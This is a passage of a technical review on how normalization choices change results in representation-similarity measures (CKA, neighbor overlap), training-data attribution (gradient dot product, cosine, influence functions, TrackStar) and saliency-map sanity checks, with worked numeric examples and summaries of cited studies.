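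The results for debiased CKA also conflict. Calibration changed its trend by at most 0.06 in Shi and colleagues' four families, but reduced it from 0.65 to −0.01 in Gröger and colleagues' study. The small change is easier to explain because, by Shi and colleagues' formula, the debiased CKA of 1,024 randomly paired examples has a standard deviation of about 0.0014, so even the highest of several hundred chance scores should be close to zero. Subtracting such a small score could erase a trend only if the raw scores hardly differed.

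Preprocessing mattered even more. Huh and colleagues' method clips extreme activation values before scaling each activation vector to length 1. When Shi and colleagues scaled the vectors without clipping, the BLOOMZ trend at the middle layer went from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbor overlap. Even the trend that remains after calibration can therefore depend on how researchers treat a few extreme values.

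### Neighbor overlap and the number of examples

Neighbor overlap is easy to compare across widths, but not across datasets of different sizes. On captioned photographs, Shi and colleagues found that the median overlap between vision and language models at k = 10 fell from 0.091 with 256 pictures to 0.0085 with 16,384. The chance level fell even faster, from 0.039 to 0.0006, so overlap rose from about 2 times chance to about 14 times.

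Neither figure shows whether the models are more or less alike on the larger dataset, because ten neighbors are the closest 4% of 256 pictures but the closest 0.06% of 16,384. When Shi and colleagues kept k at the same fraction of the dataset, the results for k = 10 and k = 100 differed by at most 4%. In *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), Koepke and colleagues had also seen overlap collapse on large datasets and inferred that models share only coarse structure. The change in scale explains at least part of that collapse.

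*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) argues that relations between inputs are converging globally as well as locally. Its evidence for global convergence comes from minimum spanning trees, which join all the inputs with the shortest possible total length of links. Such a tree always links each input to its nearest neighbor. In Shi and colleagues' tests, these nearest-neighbor links made up about 88% of the links that two models' trees shared, so most of this evidence repeats the local result.

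### Can calibration hide real agreement?

Calibration can hide weak agreement, because any score below the threshold becomes zero. In Gröger and colleagues' simulations, calibrated scores fell to zero when noise was strong enough to obscure a real shared signal. Models that score zero may therefore still be similar, but the data can't distinguish that similarity from chance.

More examples make weak agreement easier to detect. For a single pair of layers, the 95% threshold for debiased CKA is roughly 0.018 with 128 examples and 0.002 with 1,024. A true value of 0.01 would usually be set to zero with 128 examples but detected with 1,024.

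Taking the highest score across layers can hide a layer that is further above chance. In the earlier example, if the smaller model's middle layer had a CKA of 0.30 instead of 0.50, it would still be far above its chance level of 0.05. But the highest score would be the late layer's 0.40, and the calibrated result would be only 0.08. If the late layer scored no higher than its chance level of 0.35, the result would be zero.

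This doesn't explain the missing trend in Gröger and colleagues' main results, because all 204 pairs were above the threshold. But it is a good reason to report the raw score, the threshold and the layers involved along with the calibrated score.

### A distance that avoids the division

Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, studied an alternative to CKA that doesn't divide by the size of the tables. Let K and H be the two centered tables of dot products, each divided by its number of units. Apart from a constant that depends on the number of inputs, the squared distance is

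CKD² = ‖K − H‖² = ‖K‖² + ‖H‖² − 2⟨K, H⟩

where ⟨K, H⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. CKA uses the same three quantities but combines them as ⟨K, H⟩/(‖K‖‖H‖).

Each of the three has an unbiased estimator, meaning one that is correct on average at any reasonable sample size. It avoids bias by leaving out comparisons of an input or unit with itself. Adding or subtracting unbiased estimates gives another unbiased estimate, but dividing them doesn't. For example, if the true value is 2, an estimate that is equally likely to be 1 or 3 is correct on average, but its reciprocal averages (1 + 1/3)/2 = 0.67 instead of 0.5.

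Xiong and colleagues prove that no correction can make CKA unbiased in every case. They construct two systems whose true CKA is p/√(2p² − 2p + 1), where p is the proportion of one type of unit in the second system. The average of any estimate from a fixed number of sampled units is a polynomial in p. Since this formula isn't a polynomial, the average can't equal the true CKA over a whole range of p.

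They also argue that dividing by an estimated scale requires more samples, because errors in the denominator add to those in the numerator. They compared four image networks and six recordings from monkeys' brains and ranked the pairs by similarity. Rankings from small samples were less accurate with CKA than with the unnormalized distance. Part of the distance's advantage may come from scale. If some systems have much larger activations than others, the distance can rank pairs largely by that difference, which may be easy to measure.

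Whether scale should count depends on the comparison. Doubling a layer's activations multiplies its table by four, so the squared distance between the original and doubled layers is 9‖K‖², although CKA scores them as identical. When a network's activations can be rescaled without changing its outputs, the distance brings back the confound that CKA removes. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge this problem and don't recommend their distance as a general replacement.

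They also object that shuffled baselines don't correct for recording only some of a system's units. Suppose two brains have vast numbers of neurons, and across all of them every pair of different inputs has a dot product of zero. Their full tables of dot products are then identical, so the true CKA is 1. But recording 1,000 random neurons from each brain for 1,000 inputs gives a CKA of about 0.5, the same as for the unrelated 1,000-unit layers described earlier. The score is too high for those layers, where every unit was recorded, but too low for the brains, where the neurons are only a sample. Calibration would reduce both scores to roughly zero. This matters less for artificial networks, because researchers can record every unit.

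### Dividing by a ceiling

A chance baseline sets the bottom of a similarity scale. Brain researchers often set the top as well, using a reliability ceiling, which is an estimate of the most agreement that noisy data allow. Dividing by the ceiling can mislead if the ceiling changes.

Notaro, Rossato and Puthusserypady (2026) give an example in *Alignment De-Identifies Without Aligning*, using electrical brain recordings of people imagining movements. For each person, they made a table of how much the signals differed between each pair of movements. They measured agreement as the average rank correlation between two people's tables, and the ceiling as the average correlation between one person's table and the mean of everyone else's.

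They then trained a network to make the representations of different people more similar, using a CKA-based term in the loss. As they raised the weight of this term from 0 to 30, agreement on held-out data fell from 0.153 to 0.135. The gap between agreement and the ceiling shrank by 0.057, which would look like success on its own, but it shrank only because the ceiling fell by 0.074.

Notaro and colleagues point out that a ratio fails in the same way when the ceiling falls faster than agreement. Here, the ratio of average agreement to average ceiling would rise for any starting ceiling below about 0.63, and the ceilings in their three initial runs were between 0.252 and 0.456. With a starting ceiling of 0.35, for example, the ratio would rise from 0.44 to 0.49. Random seeds accounted for 57% to 69% of the variation in these measures, so the small fall in agreement may be noise. But there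 is no sign of the improvement the ratio would suggest.

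## Which training examples mattered: gradient length against gradient direction

Unlike similarity scores, training-data attribution tries to show which training examples a network learned from. It scores each example for its effect on one of the network's outputs. An exact score would require retraining the network without that example, so most methods estimate the effect from gradients. The estimate depends on each gradient's length and direction, and dividing out the length can completely change which examples rank highest.

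### From a training step to a score

Let g be the gradient of the loss on one training example and t the gradient of the loss on a test example, both at the same weights. A step of plain gradient descent on the training example, with learning rate η, changes the weights by −ηg. If the step is small, the test loss changes by about

−η t · g

The dot product t · g therefore predicts how much a step on the training example lowers the test loss. If t = (2, 1), g = (3, −1) and η = 0.01, the dot product is 5 and the test loss falls by about 0.05. If the dot product is negative, the step raises the test loss.

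The TracIn method adds up these predictions over checkpoints saved during training, while Grad-Dot uses only the final weights. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (Wei, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) derives Grad-Dot as an estimate of how a finished model would respond to a little more training with or without the example.

### Influence functions

Influence functions estimate where training would have ended if one example had counted slightly more. Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020), in *RelatIF*, set out the argument for a model whose training has reached a minimum, where the average gradient over the training set is zero. Giving one example an extra weight of ε moves the minimum by some amount Δ. The gradient must be zero at the new minimum too, so HΔ + εg = 0, where H is the Hessian. This gives Δ = −εH⁻¹g, and the test loss changes by about

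−ε tᵀH⁻¹g

The example's influence is tᵀH⁻¹g. Removing one of n examples corresponds to ε = −1/n, so removing an example with positive influence raises the test loss.

The inverse Hessian gives more weight to directions in which the loss is flat. Suppose H has 4 and 0.25 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and t = (1, 1). A training example with gradient (2, 0) has a dot product of 2 with t, and one with gradient (0, 0.5) has a dot product of 0.5. Their influences are 0.5 and 2, so the order reverses. The second example can move its parameter further because the loss on the rest of the training data curves only slightly in that direction.

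For a model with 8 billion weights, the Hessian has 64 quintillion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. Training also rarely stops exactly at a minimum, and the Hessian can have negative eigenvalues. Researchers usually handle this with damping, which adds a constant to the Hessian's diagonal.

### Why the same examples keep coming up

Both scores grow in proportion to the length of g, which tends to be large when the model fits an example badly. In logistic regression with two classes, the gradient's length is the length of the input times one minus the probability the model gives the example's label. If that probability is 0.99 for a typical example and 0.01 for a mislabeled one, and their inputs are equally long, the mislabeled example's gradient is 99 times as long. It then needs a cosine of only about 0.01 with the test gradient to match the dot product of a typical example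 whose gradient points in exactly the test gradient's direction.

Barshan and colleagues found this effect in a small image classifier. They listed the five most influential training images for each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, so the lists could have included up to 50,000 different images. The lists made with influence functions included only 4,869, and the model gave those images' labels an average probability of 0.511. The lists made with their method, RelatIF, included 26,430 different images, with an average probability of 0.928.

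The examples that dominated the rankings had large effects on the model. For each of 100 test digits, Barshan and colleagues removed the most influential training example and retrained a logistic regression model. The weights moved by 0.039 on average, and the root mean squared change in the training losses was 0.879. Both changes were about ten times smaller when they removed RelatIF's top example instead. Gradient length therefore helped show which examples affected the whole model, but it doesn't help explain why the model made a particular prediction.

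### What the remedies divide out

RelatIF identifies the training example that can change the test loss most when each example may move the model's parameters by at most a distance δ. Giving an example extra weight ε moves the parameters by ε‖H⁻¹g‖, so the largest permitted ε is δ/‖H⁻¹g‖. Multiplying this by the influence gives a score proportional to tᵀH⁻¹g/‖H⁻¹g‖. A second version instead limits the expected squared change in the model's losses, and divides by √(gᵀH⁻¹g). Barshan and colleagues derive this version using the Fisher information, a related matrix, in place of H.

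RelatIF divides only on the training side. Gradient cosine, or Grad-Cos, also divides by the length of the test gradient t. For a single test example, this doesn't change the ranking of training examples, because it divides every score by the same number. The extra division matters when researchers add up scores over many test examples, because a few long test gradients could otherwise dominate the total.

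Adam-adjusted gradients correct for differences in gradient size between weights, but not between examples. In the simplest form, researchers divide each entry of a gradient by the typical gradient size for that weight, √V, which optimizers like Adam already track. This keeps a few weights with large gradients from dominating every score. But if one example's gradient is ten times another's, it is still ten times as large after the adjustment.

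| Score | Formula | What it divides out |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product | t · g | Nothing |
| RelatIF, first version | tᵀH⁻¹g / ‖H⁻¹g‖ | How far the training example moves the weights |
| RelatIF, second version | tᵀH⁻¹g / √(gᵀH⁻¹g) | How much the training example changes the model's losses |
| Gradient cosine, or dot product of unit-norm gradients | t · g / (‖t‖ ‖g‖) | The lengths of both gradients |
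| Dot product of Adam-adjusted gradients | (t/√V) · (g/√V) | The typical gradient size of each weight |

Bacha and George (2025) show in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* that cosine similarity is a limiting case of RelatIF. With very strong damping, the matrix that replaces H is almost a multiple of the identity, so the first version of RelatIF ranks training examples in the same order as cosine similarity.

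They also compared the ten highest-ranked training images for one test image. Influence functions often returned images that looked like outliers, while cosine returned images that resembled the test image. This illustrates the problem clearly, but only for one test image, and looking similar doesn't prove that a training image affected the prediction. In a separate check on CIFAR-10, Bacha and George took one training step on each of 1,000 images chosen by cosine, and the loss on the matching test image fell by 0.22 on average. They didn't repeat this with images chosen by dot product.

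Adjusting the gradients can change document rankings a lot. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods for Language Models* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compares raw, unit-norm, Adam-adjusted and Hessian-adjusted gradients in 35 fine-tuned language models. It tests how well one method's scores predict which of two random documents another method would rank higher. Between the Adam-adjusted and Hessian-adjusted methods, accuracy was 56% on general instruction data, barely above chance, and 11 to 20 points higher on four other tasks.

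Schoenegger and Roth also found that Hessian-adjusted rankings had almost no average correlation with the other gradient rankings, although the pairwise predictions were often accurate. They conclude that methods can agree about individual comparisons without agreeing on the full ranking. But Kendall correlation is calculated from the number of pairs on which two rankings agree. Their predictor can in effect only keep or reverse the first method's order, so an accuracy of 0.75 implies a correlation of about 0.5 or −0.5. An average near zero therefore suggests that the two methods agreed for some test documents and gave roughly opposite rankings for others.

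### Tests against further training

Wei and colleagues tested the scores against the effects they are supposed to predict. They trained finished models further, with and without individual training examples, and averaged each example's effect on test losses over 100 random orderings of the data. They did this for 100 examples in each of four tabular datasets and 50 each in CIFAR-10 and a collection of movie-review sentences.

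The measure of agreement was the cosine between the list of predicted effects and the list of actual effects. Cosine does not depend on a list's overall scale, so dividing by the test gradient's length did not change the agreement. The two first-order methods therefore differed only in whether they divided by each training gradient's length.

The dot product generally agreed better with further training than cosine did. Wei and colleagues point out that their theory doesn't support dividing by the gradients' lengths, as cosine does. The agreement faded as training continued and the weights moved away from the values at which the researchers had measured the gradients. Several influence-function methods were steadier, but never agreed as well as the dot product did at its best. For the images and sentences, agreement was much weaker with every method, so the evidence for the dot product comes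 mainly from small networks on tabular data.

The result also depends on how the optimizer uses the gradient. If every step has the same length s, the weights change by −s g/‖g‖ and the test loss changes by about −s t · g/‖g‖, so cosine gives the correct ranking. But most training uses batches, and an example with a longer gradient contributes more to the batch average even if the optimizer then fixes the length of the whole step.

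### TrackStar and language-model pretraining

*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) provides the strongest evidence for dividing gradients by their length. Its method, TrackStar, searches for the training text that influenced a language model's factual answers. TrackStar adjusts each gradient by √V, compresses it to 65,536 numbers, applies an approximate Hessian correction and scales the result to length 1. The Hessian correction also reduces the weight of directions common to all the test questions, such as those that reflect how the questions are worded.

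They used mean reciprocal rank to measure how high a method ranks text that states the fact. A question scores 1 if such text comes first, 1/2 if it comes second and so on, and the final score is the average over questions. To measure influence, they took one extra training step on each of the ten highest-ranked texts separately and recorded the average change in the probability of the correct answer.

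They tested the corrections with an 8-billion-parameter model, 5,415 facts and 19.6 million sentences from Wikipedia.

| Corrections | Mean reciprocal rank | Change in answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.064 | +0.35% |
| Unit length | 0.266 | +0.65% |
| Unit length and √V | 0.300 | +0.71% |
| Unit length and ordinary Hessian correction | 0.290 | +0.85% |
| Unit length, √V and ordinary Hessian correction | 0.295 | +0.87% |
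| TrackStar | 0.365 | +0.90% |

Scaling gradients to unit length improved the reciprocal rank more than all the other corrections combined. The difference was even larger in a search of the model's full training set of 365 million web passages. The passages chosen by dot product raised the answer's probability by only 0.04%, compared with 1.95% for cosine and 2.11% for TrackStar. Without scaling to unit length, the search often returned long, irrelevant passages. A passage's gradient is the sum of the gradients for all its tokens, so long passages tend to have long gradients.

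Chang and colleagues note that the improvement in influence is surprising. The dot product is meant to predict the effect of a training step, so dividing it by gradient length should have made that prediction worse. They conclude that normalization removes noise.

The compression is probably one source of noise. Randomly compressing gradients to 65,536 numbers changes a cosine by roughly 1/√65,536, or 0.004. The error in a dot product is that 0.004 multiplied by both gradients' lengths, so it is largest for long gradients. When a search picks ten passages from 365 million, many of the highest scores could be high because of this error.

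The model's optimizer, Adafactor, may be another reason, because it normally scales down updates above a certain size. The gradient of one passage is much noisier than the average over a large batch, so many of the single-passage steps may have been scaled down to about the same length. If so, cosine would be the better first-order prediction, and the result wouldn't conflict with Wei and colleagues' result, which measured the effect of examples within ordinary batches. Recording the length of each step would test this explanation.

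The size of the search matters too. When Chang and colleagues tested an older method, TRAK, its mean reciprocal rank fell from 0.401 with only 300 wrong candidates per fact to 0.001 with all 19.6 million sentences. They attribute the failure partly to the lack of unit normalization and partly to TRAK's choice of gradients. A large collection contains many more examples with extreme gradients, so a test on a few hundred candidates can easily miss the problem.

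### When direction is the problem

Long gradients aren't the only reason some training examples rank highly for every output. Han, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity*, studied four music-generating models fine-tuned on 30,000 ten-second segments. They scored every segment against 480 generated pieces, standardized the scores for each piece, and averaged each segment's scores over all the pieces to get its global influence. They then calculated how much of the total variation in the scores came from global influence.

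| Method | MusicGen-S | InspireMusic-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product | 10.6% | 40.3% |
| Gradient cosine | 10.6% | 40.1% |
| LoGra | 5.9% | 13.4% |
| TRAK | 3.2% | 3.6% |
| Expected by chance | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Dividing gradients by their length made almost no difference. For the dot product, the rank correlation between global influence and gradient length was between −0.06 and 0.15 in the four models. The gradients of the generated pieces partly shared a direction, and segments whose gradients pointed in that direction scored highly for every piece. Cosine similarity keeps the direction, so it can't remove this effect. LoGra and TRAK reduce the weight of directions that many training gradients share, and their scores contained much less global influence.

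This doesn't contradict the TrackStar results, because the segments' gradients probably had similar lengths. Global influence under the dot product had a rank correlation of at least 0.99 with influence based on direction alone, so gradient length can have had little effect on the ranking. All the segments were ten seconds long, whereas the web passages varied in size up to 2,048 tokens.

Global influence also had a real effect on the models. Han and colleagues removed the 3,000 segments with the highest global scores and repeated the fine-tuning. In all four models, this made the generated pieces less likely than removing 3,000 random segments did. With the dot product, the average log-probability per token fell by 0.0018 more than with random removal in MusicGen-S, and by 0.012 more in InspireMusic-1.5B. The researchers therefore report global influence separately rather than discarding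 it, since a scheme that pays musicians for their influence on a model might need to count it.

### Rewarding tasks with useful gradients

Attribution scores can also guide what a model trains on next. In *CompassPlay* (2026), one language model invents coding tasks and learns by solving them. It earns a reward for a task when the gradient from solving that task aligns with the gradient from a set of reference problems. The dot product of the two gradients predicts how much a small training step on the new task would lower the reference loss, but the model can also raise the dot product by inventing tasks with longer gradients.

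The researchers compared the two rewards in a pair of 200-step runs. The invented tasks were all about code, so mathematics was out of domain. The dot product led on mathematics tests until about step 160, when cosine overtook it. The table gives average accuracy over steps 150 to 200.

| Reward | Coding, in domain | Mathematics, out of domain |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 55.99% | 45.16% |
| Cosine | 58.31% | 48.13% |

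Each reward was tested in only one run, and all the runs used the same random seed. In the paper's main experiments, which used cosine with a less noisy kind of gradient, the standard deviation across three seeds was 2.87 points in mathematics and 0.18 in coding. The mathematics gap of 2.97 points could therefore easily be due to chance. The coding gap is more convincing, but confirming it would still take more seeds.

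In a theorem-proving version of the method, using cosine created a different loophole. The model that invented theorems could see the theorem whose proof supplied the reference gradient, and copying it easily produced a high cosine. By iteration 75, 96% of the eligible theorems were close copies. Multiplying the reward by a measure of novelty kept the share of close copies below 0.5% from iteration 60 onward.

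### Finding mislabeled data

An exact copy has a cosine of 1 because its gradient is the same as the original's. This makes cosine useless for a common way of finding labeling errors, which scores each training example against itself. With the dot product, this self-influence is

g · g = ‖g‖²

Examples with long gradients score high. Mislabeled examples often have long gradients, so a person can check the highest-scoring ones first. Cosine similarity gives every example the same score, ‖g‖²/(‖g‖ ‖g‖) = 1, so it cannot rank them.

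In *dattri*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) changed some of the labels in training sets of 5,000 images. They then measured the probability that each method ranks a mislabeled example above a correctly labeled one, which is 0.5 by chance. On handwritten digits, most methods beat chance and some came close to 1, but cosine similarity, which ignores gradient length, did not beat chance. On CIFAR-10, only TRAK clearly beat chance. Gradient length can therefore help identify wrong labels, but not reliably in every network.

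Normalizing both the training gradient and the test gradient loses the information. The second version of RelatIF normalizes only the training gradient, so each example's self-score is gᵀH⁻¹g/√(gᵀH⁻¹g) = √(gᵀH⁻¹g). This is the square root of its ordinary self-influence, so the ranking stays the same. A method that divides out the training example's effect on the model can therefore still find mislabeled data if it keeps the test gradient's length.

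### Predicted effect or relevance

To predict the effect of a training step, one must choose what to hold constant across examples. The dot product compares examples at the same learning rate, and cosine compares them at the same step length. Bacha and George also derive a score for steps that lower each training example's own loss by the same amount, which is the dot product divided by the squared length of g. The three scores can each rank a different example first. In the table, t = (1, 0), and the training gradients are (5, 12) for A, (0.8, 0.6) for B and (0.06, 0.08) for C.

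| Same for every example | Score | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | t · g | 5 | 0.8 | 0.06 |
| Length of the step | t · g / ‖g‖ | 0.38 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Fall in the training example's loss | t · g / ‖g‖² | 0.03 | 0.8 | 6 |

The dot product, ideally with the optimizer's own adjustment, is the natural measure of an example's effect in ordinary batch training. Influence functions are meant to predict the effect of removing an example and training to a new minimum. Cosine similarity is better suited to finding examples specifically relevant to a prediction, because an example can't rank highly just by having a large effect on everything.

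In the search of 365 million passages, a standard word-matching method called BM25 was better than TrackStar at finding text that stated the fact, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.687 compared with 0.338. But training on TrackStar's passages raised the answer's probability about two and a half times as much as training on BM25's. Many of TrackStar's passages mentioned only one of the names in the question, or reinforced a common answer, without stating the fact. BM25 is therefore the better tool for finding a source to cite, and TrackStar for finding text that changes the model's answer.

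Kachler, Sileo and Denis (2026), in *Influcoder*, trained a small text encoder to reproduce a language model's rankings by gradient cosine without computing new gradients. The encoder was 18 to 35 times faster than LoGra. In a search for 66 toxic examples among 10,000, it scored 0.646, where 1 is perfect and a random ranking would get about 0.007. LESS, which uses gradient cosine directly, scored 0.659. DataInf, whose scores were nearly the same as Grad-Dot's in Wei and colleagues' tests, scored only 0.152. DataInf's lower score is consistent with the case for dividing by length, but the methods also differ in other ways, and DataInf did almost as well as LESS at finding the sources of facts.

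Kachler and colleagues judge the encoder's rankings by how well they match gradient cosine, so a good match doesn't show that the rankings predict the effect of training. The encoder also compares texts by cosine, which gives every text a similarity of 1 with itself, so Influcoder's self-influence scores can't identify mislabeled data either.

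## Attribution to inputs and components: dividing by the maximum or the total

Attribution can also trace a single prediction back to parts of the input or to components inside the network. Their contributions often have opposite signs, since one pixel can count for a class and another against it. Before dividing the contributions by the largest one or by their total, a researcher has to decide whether to keep the signs.

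### From scores to a picture

A saliency map scores each pixel of an image by its contribution to a classifier's output and shows the scores as a picture. The simplest score is the gradient of a class's logit with respect to the pixel. A method called gradient × input multiplies this by the pixel's value. Integrated gradients compares the image x with a baseline image b, often a black one. It averages the gradient along the straight line between the two images and multiplies the average by the difference in the pixel's value:

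(xᵢ − bᵢ) × (average of ∂F/∂xᵢ between b and x)

where F is the logit. The scores of all the pixels add up to F(x) − F(b).

To display a map, researchers usually take absolute values, clip the largest ones at some limit and divide by the maximum, so that the brightest pixel is 1. Clipping keeps one extreme pixel from making all the others look black. For example, dividing scores of 100, 2 and 1 by the maximum gives 1, 0.02 and 0.01. Clipping at 2 first gives 1, 1 and 0.5, which makes the small scores visible but hides that the first score was 50 times the second.

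Suppose three pixels contribute +6, −5 and +1 to a logit, for a net effect of 2.

| Contribution | Share of net effect | Share of absolute total | Absolute value divided by maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| +6 | 300% | 50% | 1 |
| −5 | −250% | 42% | 0.83 |
| +1 | 50% | 8% | 0.17 |

Shares of the net effect keep the signs but become huge when the contributions nearly cancel. If the second contribution were −6.9, the net effect would be 0.1 and the first pixel's share would be 6,000%. Shares of the absolute total stay between 0% and 100% but don't show that the second pixel counted against the class.

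Contributions of +0.006, −0.005 and +0.001 would give the same table. Dividing by the maximum makes a map for a logit that the image barely affects look as vivid as a map for a logit it affects 1,000 times as much.

### The randomization test

In 2018, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues at Google Brain asked whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. In *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, they reported that networks with random weights produced maps much like those of trained networks. Their fuller paper, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), developed this into a test that many researchers still use.

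The test replaces the trained weights of the output layer with random ones, then those of the layer below, and so on until the whole network is random. At each stage, it compares the new map with the original. A map that explains what the network learned should change. Adebayo and colleagues applied the test in 17 stages to Inception v3, a large image classifier, and also to smaller networks trained on images of digits and clothing.

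They measured similarity in four ways. The first two were Spearman rank correlations of the pixel values, one using absolute values and the other signed values. The third was the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the maps patch by patch, and the fourth compared the directions of edges in the two maps. As a null baseline, they compared gradient maps of 50 images with random noise, and all four scores were within 0.002 of zero.

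The gradient passed the test, as did GradCAM, which makes a coarse map from the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, which computes a gradient but discards negative values at each ReLU on the way back, failed because its maps barely changed however many layers were random. In one example, the maps for a network trained to estimate a child's age from a bone X-ray were almost indistinguishable from those for a fully random network.

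For integrated gradients and gradient × input, the rank correlation stayed high when the maps used absolute values, but fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized when the maps kept their signs. In the absolute-value maps, the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of Inception were randomized.

A second test compared a normal network with one trained on shuffled labels until it had memorized more than 95% of them. For the network trained on shuffled labels, guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a digit. The maps from integrated gradients changed, particularly in sign, but the digit was still easy to see.

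### What the absolute values did

The fuller paper included signed scores after an objection to the first paper. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) argued in *A Note about* that the high similarity for integrated gradients came from ignoring signs and from counting pixels that must score zero.

With a black baseline, a black pixel always gets a score of zero, because xᵢ − bᵢ is zero whatever the network has learned. About 80% of the pixels in a typical handwritten digit are black. With absolute values, these pixels tie for last place in both maps, which makes the rankings agree. If a share p of the pixels is zero in both maps and the remaining scores are positive and unrelated, the Spearman correlation is about

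3p / (3p + (1 − p)²)

This gives 0.86 when half the pixels are zero and 0.98 when 80% are. When the scores keep their signs and are positive about as often as negative, the zeros fall in the middle of both rankings and no longer create a correlation.

Sundararajan and Taly measured the effect of each choice on 50 digits.

| Pixels compared | Signs | Correlation after randomization |
|---|---|---|
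| All | Ignored | Nearly 1 |
| Only those that aren't black | Ignored | About 0.4 |
| All | Kept | About 0 |

The remaining 0.4 comes from the image. Integrated gradients multiplies by pixel brightness, so even unrelated gradients give larger absolute scores to brighter pixels. When Sundararajan and Taly multiplied the same digits by pairs of random vectors, they got an average correlation of 0.42. That 0.42 is a fairer null baseline for absolute scores than noise, because both maps in the test come from the same image.

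Dividing by the maximum did not contribute to this, since it leaves the order of the pixels unchanged, but it did affect the pictures. As more layers were randomized, the sum of the integrated gradients fell towards zero along with the logit, and rescaling every map to the full range of brightness hid the fall. The size of the fall also depends on the size of the random weights, so it is a poor measure of how much learned information the randomization destroyed.

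The result for integrated gradients on digits therefore depended on whether absolute values were used. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found the same sensitivity in Inception, where the method's rank correlation was close to zero once the last layer was random. But Adebayo and colleagues were right that a person looking at the usual absolute-value image could miss the change, and the objection to absolute values doesn't answer the criticism of guided backpropagation.

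### Problems that a better divisor doesn't fix

Unlike rank correlation, SSIM depends on the scale of the maps. One of its two factors is

(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps within a patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances and C₂ is a small constant. Suppose C₂ is 0.0009, a common choice for scores between 0 and 1. Two unrelated patches with variances of 0.1 give 0.0045. If both maps are 1,000 times smaller, the same factor is 0.9998, so the patches look practically identical. Some normalization is therefore necessary.

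In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) argue against dividing an attribution map by its maximum, because the maximum depends on a single extreme pixel. In a map of 50,000 pixels with a typical size of 1, raising the largest score from 4 to 8 halves every other normalized score. They propose dividing instead by the root mean square, the square root of the average squared score, which would rise by only about 0.05% in this example. They prefer it to the standard deviation because it measures distance from zero, the score that means no contribution.

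Guided backpropagation still did badly on the test with this divisor, so dividing by the maximum did not cause its failure. But it did much better than the gradient and integrated gradients on an occlusion test, in which Binder and colleagues blurred the 30 highest-scoring regions in each of 1,000 images and measured the average drop in the classifier's confidence.

They give two reasons for the disagreement. The first is that noise does well on the randomization test. If a method returns random scores, the covariance between its maps is about zero, so SSIM is low and the method passes, even though its maps explain nothing. Gradients in deep ReLU networks are noisy, which gives gradient-based methods an advantage. Dividing by a constant doesn't remove this advantage, because zero covariance stays zero.

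The second is that randomizing the top layers leaves much of the network's behavior intact, so a faithful map should stay similar. Suppose a unit with random weights receives two equally large groups of inputs, and every input in one group is at least ten times as large as any in the other. If the large inputs make a positive total contribution, the chance that the small ones contribute as much is at most about 3%. The parts of an image that strongly activate the lower layers therefore tend to dominate the output even after randomization. In a residual network, randomizing one layer also left the logits strongly correlated with their original values, because the skip connection bypassed that layer.

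Both arguments are good reasons not to rank methods by how much their maps change. The occlusion result is weaker evidence for guided backpropagation. Its maps resemble the output of an edge detector, and blurring removes edges, so a plain edge detector might also do well. Testing one would help show whether guided backpropagation's success depends on the network. Binder and colleagues still accept the randomization test as a yes-or-no check.

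Whether a saliency method passes a sanity check can depend on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. The gradient and guided backpropagation both passed, because they highlighted the relevant object in trained networks and gave visibly different maps in a random one.

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber et al., 2024) revised the test in two ways. Smooth MPRT averages the maps of 50 noisy copies of each image before comparing them, and randomizes the network from the bottom up. The averaging made gradient-based methods look worse, as expected if noise had helped them, but hardly affected guided backpropagation. The largest SSIM gap between methods shrank from 0.38 to 0.34 in one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 in another, so the noise removed by averaging explains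 about a tenth of the gap.

Efficient MPRT doesn't compare the two maps pixel by pixel. It sorts each map's scores into bins, computes the entropy ξ of the bin counts, and reports the relative increase after the whole network is random:

(ξ_random − ξ_trained) / ξ_trained

A method that always returns similar noise gets a score of about zero, so it no longer passes. But entropy doesn't depend on where the attribution values are in the image, so a map whose bright region moved from a dog to the background could also get a score of zero.

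Researchers still use the original test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports low similarity using absolute rank correlation. Ignoring signs tends to raise this score, so the choice to ignore them can't explain the low result, although noise could. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses the test only to supplement other evidence and cites the test's known shortcomings.

### Attribution graphs for language models

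The same choice between signed and absolute shares arises when researchers trace how a language model produced a word. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) do this with attribution graphs in *Circuit Tracing*. They first train a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that imitates the model's feed-forward layers. It does so using features, which are units that are mostly inactive and often have a recognizable meaning. For example, one feature might respond to the word "digital" and another might promote the answer "DAG".

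For a given prompt, they replace the feed-forward layers with these features and add error terms for whatever the features fail to reproduce. They also hold the attention patterns and the divisors in the normalization layers at their original values. Each feature's input is then a simple sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error terms. The contribution of source s to target t is

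A(s→t) = aₛ w(s→t)

where aₛ is the source's activation and w(s→t) is the weight connecting them on that prompt. These contributions are the edges of the graph.

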